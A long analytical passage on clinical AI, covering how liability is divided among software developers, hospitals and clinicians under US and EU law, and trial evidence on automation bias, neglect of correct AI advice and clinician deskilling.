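A licence agreement between a software company and a clinic was important in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided on May 26, 2023. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, Joshua, a 29-year-old whose father had just died of a congenital heart defect, went to a family medicine clinic in August 2015 to find out whether he had inherited it.

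The clinic, Isaac Health, licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a company in Texas. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software compared each result with set protocols and marked it normal or abnormal. Joshua's heart ultrasound came back normal. A nurse practitioner advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, the nurse practitioner also told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

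One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Joshua died, and believed that HeartWise had received only the measurements. HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor reviews the data before a report goes back to the clinic, because the company does not exercise clinical judgment. Each side seems to have left that judgment to the other.

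Joshua's widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

| Claim | Against | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The clinic and its two doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
| Negligence | HeartWise | Rejected | Several reasons, listed below |
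| Fraud | HeartWise | Revived | Evidence that its website helped persuade Joshua to go |
| Fraud | The clinic | Rejected | No evidence that its sign and brochures changed what he did |

Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* summarises the negligence ruling for HeartWise as resting on "multiple reasons". The opinion gives these:

1. Under the licence agreement, HeartWise had to provide the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. Interpreting scans, diagnosing and referring patients were the doctors' job, and those were the tasks that Sampson accused HeartWise of doing badly. HeartWise could have been responsible for entering wrong data or using inaccurate protocols, but she had alleged neither.
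2. She had no evidence of either. Her own experts described the programme as a screening tool that was never meant to diagnose. One of them, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme built for people in their 50s, and expressly did not criticise HeartWise.
3. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint had not alleged this and her experts had not supported it.
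4. The mistakes she described were mistakes in medical care, which a state statute, the Alabama Medical Liability Act, governs. She had conceded that the Act did not apply to HeartWise.

Bettelheim attributes the result to the licence agreement, which left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". That clause supported the first reason, but the ruling doesn't mean a developer can escape negligence claims just by including it in a contract. The court agreed with Sampson that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, but rejected her claim because she had not shown such a mistake. A patient who alleged from the start that a detector's threshold was wrong, and brought an expert to prove it, would have a much better case.

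The fourth reason is more troubling. A developer whose software does something very close to diagnosis could argue that ordinary negligence law doesn't apply because any error was an error of medical care, and that medical law doesn't apply because the developer is not a healthcare provider. The argument worked here partly because of Sampson's concession and the wording of one state's statute, so other courts may well not accept it.

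The revived fraud claim shows a limit to what careful contracts can do. HeartWise's lawyers stressed that it offered screening, not diagnosis, but its brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court did not decide whether the company's advertising was false or caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. A dissenting opinion would have ended the fraud claim as well. Joshua had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister, and had not ticked the box for the internet.

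The case is a useful example of how a court divides responsibility between a software company and a clinic, but it binds only courts in Alabama and has little to do with AI. The opinion refers to "protocols" that a doctor developed, and the complaint to "proprietary algorithms", but nothing in either suggests machine learning or a language model.

### California's vetoed bill

Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. The bill would have barred defendants from arguing that a clinician's failure to override an AI system was a superseding cause, and would have protected staff who overrode one. It would have complemented AB 1979, which does not deal with compensation.

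The bar on the superseding-cause defence had a sensible purpose. A developer that persuades a court that the radiologist's mistake broke the chain of causation pays nothing, even if its software was badly made. Without that defence, a jury could still assign the radiologist a share of the fault. The best objection is probably that courts already reject the defence when the clinician's mistake was foreseeable. A complete ban would therefore matter mainly in the extreme cases where the defence is most reasonable, such as when a doctor ignored an obvious malfunction for months.

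California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A hospital that let software send out "no bleed" reports couldn't defend itself by claiming that the software acted autonomously. But the law expressly allows defendants to present other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so they can still blame the radiologist.

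How much money the patient collects depends partly on which defendants can pay. Under California law, each defendant at fault is generally responsible for all of the patient's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If a jury puts 70% of the fault on a developer that has gone bankrupt and 30% on the hospital, the patient can collect all of the economic losses from the hospital but only 30% of the compensation for pain and suffering.

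An existing statute forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. It should cover a radiologist who reports that the detector keeps missing bleeds. But a radiologist who only overrides the detector more often than her manager likes has not clearly made a complaint, and would have to rely on AB 1979 or general employment law.

### What the American Medical Association wants

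The AMA has argued for years that doctors should not be liable for other people's software errors. In an earlier policy, it sought to make developers of autonomous AI, rather than physicians, liable for the AI's errors, as MedTech Dive reported at the time. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the association, told TechNation that it "seems misguided" to place all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user.

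On October 29, 2026, the association published a fuller framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the association's recent guidance for organisations. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the association's main argument is that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also opposes vendors' indemnification clauses. This may be its most practical part, because a fair division of fault in court does little for a practice that has already agreed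 to cover the vendor's share.

In November the association went further and asked for legislation. Besides the shield for physicians who use an AI product as intended, it wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, according to Bettelheim. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require a particular AI product and its errors cause harm.

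One of the association's examples is a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to verify the recommendation. The example is persuasive because even a careful bedside examination would not reveal the missing result. It is less persuasive when applied to the bleed detector, because the radiologist can see the whole scan.

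Much would depend on the words "as intended". If the developer's instructions require radiologists to read every scan in full, a radiologist who signed reports without reading them did not use the detector as intended and would lose the protection, which seems right. But if the instructions require more checking than a night shift allows, almost no doctor would qualify.

Hospitals want developers to do the monitoring, but they would presumably resist being made responsible for tools they require their staff to use. A hospital could respond by making the tool optional, which would not help patients if the tool is good. Device makers have mainly argued against heavier monitoring duties.

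Patients' lawyers would probably welcome the insurance and disclosure rules but oppose the shield for doctors. Adding a defendant helps their clients, but a patient who loses the claim against the doctor and then can't prove a defect in the software gets nothing. Lawyers in California also have a reason to want developers as defendants, because the state caps compensation for pain and suffering in claims against healthcare providers but not against product manufacturers.

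Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Courts may be moving that way, but *Sampson* gives his view limited support because the claim that survived against the software company was about its advertising.

### Europe's new product liability rules

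The EU has settled several of these questions in patients' favour. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. Member states must write the new rules into national law.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and online software. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to do so. A patient could compare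 the detector to a smoke alarm that failed to sound, although a developer that had disclosed a 5% miss rate would reply that nobody was entitled to expect the detector to catch every case.

Two procedural rules should help patients who can't inspect the software. First, if a patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Second, if technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The directive's preamble gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

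The directive also blocks the main ways a company could shift liability to the clinician when a patient claims compensation. The company can't reduce what it owes the patient even if someone else's act or omission, such as the radiologist's failure to override the AI, contributed to the harm. It can't limit its liability to the patient by contract either. After paying, the company may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, and the radiologist's mistake still matters in that dispute.

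It is somewhat unclear how the new directive applies to language models. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In *KRONE* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable as a producer for a health column that wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also just information. The defect probably lies in the software that generated the advice, but no court has settled this.

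Hospitals mostly fall outside the directive because they use products rather than make them. A hospital that substantially modifies a detector, perhaps by retraining it on its own scans, could count as its manufacturer. Otherwise a patient who thinks the hospital chose or monitored the tool badly has to rely on national negligence law.

The European Commission had planned to make such claims easier to prove. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so.

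Patients lost little where AI was used for decision support, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases where the AI only gave advice and a human then made the decision. The reasoning was that the harm could be traced to the human in the usual way. A patient whose radiologist signed a wrong report, for example, would have gained little from the proposal. Critics of the current arrangements dispute the underlying assumption that the human's decision is the natural place to look for fault.

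### The liability sink

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator can instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators and the press blamed the operators for failing to notice an open valve, but the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

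In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues worried that a clinician who must approve an AI's recommendations would absorb legal risk as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. She did not design the software, usually did not choose it and can't see how it works, but she becomes responsible for the decision when she approves it. A patient will also find it easier to prove that a doctor misread a scan than that a developer chose the wrong training data.

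The usual reply is that someone has to be the last check, and a person who faces no consequences for missing errors has less reason to look for them. This argument has considerable merit. A radiologist can open the images, and her signature would be worthless if a rule excused her from doing so. Physicians Practice (2026) relays a warning that clinicians who passively accept AI recommendations or notes are accepting liability for whatever is in them. That seems fair for an AI scribe, since the doctor was in the room and can correct the draft in a minute or two.

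The reply is much weaker when the clinician lacks the means to check. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 117 of 1,000 scans and missed one bleed among the remaining 883. If a proper reading takes four minutes, a radiologist would need nearly 59 hours to search those 883 scans for the missed bleed. At forty seconds each, she would need a little under ten. Liability may make her want to spend four minutes on each scan, but only the hospital can give her that time, and only the developer can make the software miss fewer bleeds. If she alone pays for the missed bleed, the hospital has little financial reason to give her more time, and the developer has little to improve the software.

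This suggests that each party should be liable for what it controlled. She would answer for not opening the images, the hospital for the length of the list and the developer for undisclosed weaknesses in the software. But several of these failures often contribute to the same missed bleed, and a patient who has to sort them out before being paid may give up. One way to avoid this is to let the patient collect full damages from any of the defendants, who then divide the cost among themselves. This can be hard on a solvent hospital that was only slightly at fault.

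Clinicians may fear a damaged professional record more than the money. An English hospital doctor sued over NHS treatment normally pays nothing personally, because the NHS covers the claim, and American doctors carry insurance or have an employer that does. But a payment made on an American doctor's behalf generally goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals consult before they hire, and an English doctor may still face an investigation by the General Medical Council. A liability shield would not remove the risk of discipline. It is therefore less dangerous than it sounds, because doctors would still have a reason to check the AI's advice, but it would also protect them from blame less than the AMA's campaign might lead them to expect.

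## Whether clinicians catch AI errors

The risk of discipline or a lawsuit gives a radiologist a reason to check the software's output but doesn't make her checks accurate. The authority claim, that no AI output should take effect until a clinician decides, assumes that the clinician's review will improve the decision. Researchers have tested this on mammograms, colonoscopies, written cases and patients in working clinics. Their results seem to conflict, partly because most studies compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. Requiring a clinician's approval is justified only if her review produces better decisions than the software alone, and few studies have measured that.

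### When a review improves the result

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A clinician reviews every output, corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *o* of the correct outputs. After her review, the share of correct decisions is:

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − o) + ec

If an AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and a clinician corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly changes a share o of its correct answers, the final accuracy is (1 − e)(1 − o) + ec. The AI's accuracy alone is 1 − e. Her review therefore improves accuracy only when ec is greater than (1 − e)o, which means that she fixes more errors than she creates.

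Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a clinician corrects 40 of those errors. If she also overturns 2% of the 900 correct outputs, she introduces 18 errors, and 922 decisions end up right. If she overturns 5%, she introduces 45 errors, and only 895 end up right, fewer than the 900 the AI would get right alone.

| AI errors (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct outputs overturned (o) | AI alone | After review |
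|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 90% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 90% | 89.5% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.2% | 99% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 99% | 97.4% |

If the AI is wrong in only 1% of 1,000 cases, the same clinician has ten errors to find and fixes four. Her review then helps only if she wrongly overrides fewer than four of the 990 correct outputs, so *o* must be below about 0.4%. A 2% rate of wrongful overrides was acceptable with the weaker system but does more harm than good with this one. As software improves, a reviewer must overrule it less often and more accurately for review to help. This is already a practical concern for some tasks, given results such as those of Microsoft's MAI-DxO study.

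The formula counts all mistakes equally, although some do more harm than others. The bleed detector in the earlier example made 99 mistakes in 1,000 scans, so its *e* is about 10%, but 98 of them were false flags and only one was a missed bleed. A radiologist who dismissed half of the false flags and one real bleed would make 48 fewer mistakes than the detector alone, even though dismissing the real bleed could seriously harm the patient.

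It is also hard to change *c* without changing *o*. A radiologist who becomes more suspicious of the software will probably catch more of its errors and reject more of its correct flags. It therefore helps to distinguish automation bias, which lowers *c*, from neglect of correct advice, which raises *o*. Warning clinicians not to trust the AI might reduce automation bias but make neglect worse. Loss of skill develops more slowly and could affect both numbers, and it also harms patients whenever the software is switched off.

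### Automation bias

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists were shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product while they rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

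The suggestions were right in 28 of 40 cases, so accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 70%.

| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Overall, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced readers did better than the suggestions alone, by a slight margin. Automation bias is one reason, since even these readers misrated more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. But all three groups also gave a different rating in nearly a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. Some of that may be ordinary disagreement, because radiologists often differ by one category on this scale. The AI was simulated, its 30% error rate was far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product,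 and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

An AI system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. An eye-tracking study included in *Augmentation or erosion?* measured errors of omission. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong. If radiologists respond to a bleed detector in the same way, a negative result will make them less likely to find a bleed it missed,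 even if the detector's instructions tell them to read every scan in full.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. This appears to be the experiment Bonta cited in support of AB 1979. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

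A standard AI model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations clearly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the information they needed to distrust the model but mostly didn't use it. This is a problem for laws that rely on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation.

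*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

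Performance on the altered cases probably fell more than this average suggests. Doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the mixed set. If the doctors with the mixed set did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they were right on about 62% of the altered ones. They caught or avoided most of the errors, but missed too many for a review meant to be the patient's main protection. The 20 hours of training that every doctor received wasn't enough to prevent this, but the trial can't show whether it helped because it had no untrained group.

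A trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice in each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone. Automation bias can therefore be reduced, but because the ratings came from three other language models, the result is partly evidence that AI can catch AI's errors and that doctors will heed its warnings.

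A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, after statistical adjustment, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference could have been due to chance. Because some cases are hard for both doctors and software, a study that only counts agreement with wrong advice will overstate automation bias.

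Bad advice from a person may do as much harm as bad advice from AI. In another experiment covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. But one faulty model can be used for thousands of patients a week, far more than the few a colleague advises on.

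Some specialists resist bad AI advice fairly well. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice and mostly trusted themselves. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) contrasts this result with that of its own pilot study, in which the participants, mainly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported lower trust in them.

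Clinicians may keep missing an AI's errors even after experience with it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less so. The doctors could have learned from the results of each treatment that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so. The law may add to the pressure to agree with AI, since mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had rejected an AI's correct flag.

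### Neglect of correct advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference tools, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

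This is one of the few experiments that compares clinicians using AI with the AI alone. The doctors using AI scored 76%, well below the AI's 92%. These scores are not quite the same as the shares in the formula, but if we treat them as such, a reviewer who fixed 40% of the AI's errors would have to throw out about a fifth of its correct work to end up at 76%.

But the doctors may not have seen such good answers. The researchers carefully developed the prompt for the model's solo runs, while the doctors wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 had used a language model less than once a month or never. The solo result also came from only three runs through the six cases. Doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers didn't test this. Still, the trial suggests that doctors don't automatically become more accurate when they have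 access to a more accurate system.

Better evidence of neglect comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual order of review by having a language model check the decisions that clinicians enter in the record. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

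*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult, a decision-support tool, with 49 who didn't, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The raters saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

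In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left the problem uncorrected almost as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. Some alerts went unheeded because clinicians wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicines. Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of alerts left uncorrected then fell substantially. Clinicians also began to avoid the mistakes in the first place, and the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

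*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, run from April to July 2025 without extra incentives to use the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with no effect.

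An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Was the advice sound? | 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate; 40 neutral; 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate |
| Did the clinician follow it? | 195 fully; 573 partly; 232 not at all |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | 284 yes; 716 no |

Clinicians could have followed bad advice in at most 42 of these alerts and neglected good advice in 918. Following an alert only in part can be sensible, for example if it suggests several tests and the patient can afford only one. But the panel thought most of the responses were unjustified. In these clinics, neglect was a bigger problem than automation bias, and a campaign to make clinicians more sceptical of the AI would probably have harmed patients.

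The tool did help some patients. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her spot a child's heart problem, which a specialist later confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. In a sample of 2,000 visits, panel members were also more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. For the tool to have a larger effect on patients, clinicians might have had to act on more of its alerts, as they did in the earlier study after coaching.

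### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI every day may gradually become worse at the task it helps with. The main evidence is from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

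A fall of six points in three months is alarming if AI caused it, but the study wasn't randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed once the software was available. Doctors used to the software may also have been less attentive on days without it, which is a change in behaviour more than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

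| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from the software. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The confidence interval for their odds of finding a polyp after AI ran from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The Polish study's adjusted estimate of 31% lower is outside that range.

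The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, but in a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, much of the software's benefit came from adenomas 5 mm or smaller. If doctors stop looking for the growths that the software is best at finding, the Norwegian trial could have missed this change. Some of the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial also did very few colonoscopies after the software was removed.

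Some evidence even suggests that AI can build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI, but six people are too few to settle the question. Together, these studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but not an established effect. None of them tests WHO's fear about clinicians who have relied on AI for many years.

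These problems need different remedies. To counter automation bias, clinicians need a prompt, such as the traffic light, to recheck doubtful outputs. If they neglect the AI's advice, they need it to arrive in time and need feedback on what happens when they ignore it, as at Penda. Clinicians also have to practise without the software to maintain their skills. Those skills have to be measured without it too, because a doctor's results with AI could stay high while her own ability declined.

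### Trials in which patients did better

The strongest evidence for combining clinicians and AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

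Finding more cancers is not enough to show that AI improves screening, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial set out only to show that AI was not much worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

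MASAI is good evidence for decision support. Radiologists using AI sent no larger a share of healthy women for further tests than those in the control group, which suggests that they rejected most of the software's false alarms. The trial is weaker evidence that every output needs as much human review as possible, because the group with less review did at least as well. If every control mammogram had two readings, the 44% cut in readings means that nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had only one. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

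Randomised trials of colonoscopy also found a benefit from AI. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Pedersen and colleagues note that more recent studies of everyday practice cast doubt on whether the benefit is that large.

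Language models have helped with diagnosis too. In the Spanish simulation, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. Consultations with AI took about 11% longer. The doctors without AI had no reference tools, unlike those in the trial by Goh and colleagues. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

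### Why the results conflict

The task probably explains more of the conflict than anything else. When software marks a spot on a mammogram or a possible polyp, the doctor can look there and decide. When a language model proposes a diagnosis, checking it takes much of the reasoning needed to diagnose the patient independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* presents this as a hypothesis for why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended cases, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, the bleed detector's flags should be easier to check than its clean results.

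Some AI errors become visible only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, before independent researchers had evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Nurses who saw one alert at a time could hardly have noticed these rates, but a hospital would have found them by counting its own missed cases and false alerts.

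Clinicians' expertise does not consistently affect how much AI improves their performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine of them, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Explanations of the AI's output improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured this, did not improve it in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong.

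The accuracy of the AI also varies widely between studies. Experimenters plant many errors because they need enough of them to measure, so the advice was wrong in 30% of the mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and in half of the cases that some doctors saw in the Pakistani trial. This gives reviewers many chances to correct the AI. If the very experienced mammogram readers had behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, their review would have lowered accuracy from 95% to about 80%. They would probably have deferred to it more, because people tend to do so when a system is usually right. They would then have overturned fewer correct outputs, but they might also have missed a larger share of the rare errors. We therefore can't assume that values of *c* and *o* measured with a poor system apply to a good one.

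The effect of time pressure is a serious gap in the evidence. The FDA expects automation bias to be worse in urgent decisions, but the trials described here did not compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones. Most gave participants far more time than a busy radiologist has. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, those using GPT-4 in the American trial took a median of nearly nine minutes, and consultations in the Kenyan trial lasted a median of 11 minutes. A radiologist with forty seconds per scan would probably catch fewer errors than these doctors did, so the trial results may not apply to her work.

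Finally, only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI. In a written case, the doctor and the AI usually have the same information, so the doctor has little basis for contradicting the AI. In a clinic, she can examine the patient, ask another question or wait for a test result, which should help her catch errors. But she may also be interrupted, tired or responsible for 20 other patients, which could make errors harder to catch.

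One trial in real care looked for automation bias and didn't find it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot that supported patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers checked the doctors' notes for signs that they had adopted the chatbot's assessments, and could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error. Doctors who ignored the chatbot entirely would have produced the same result.

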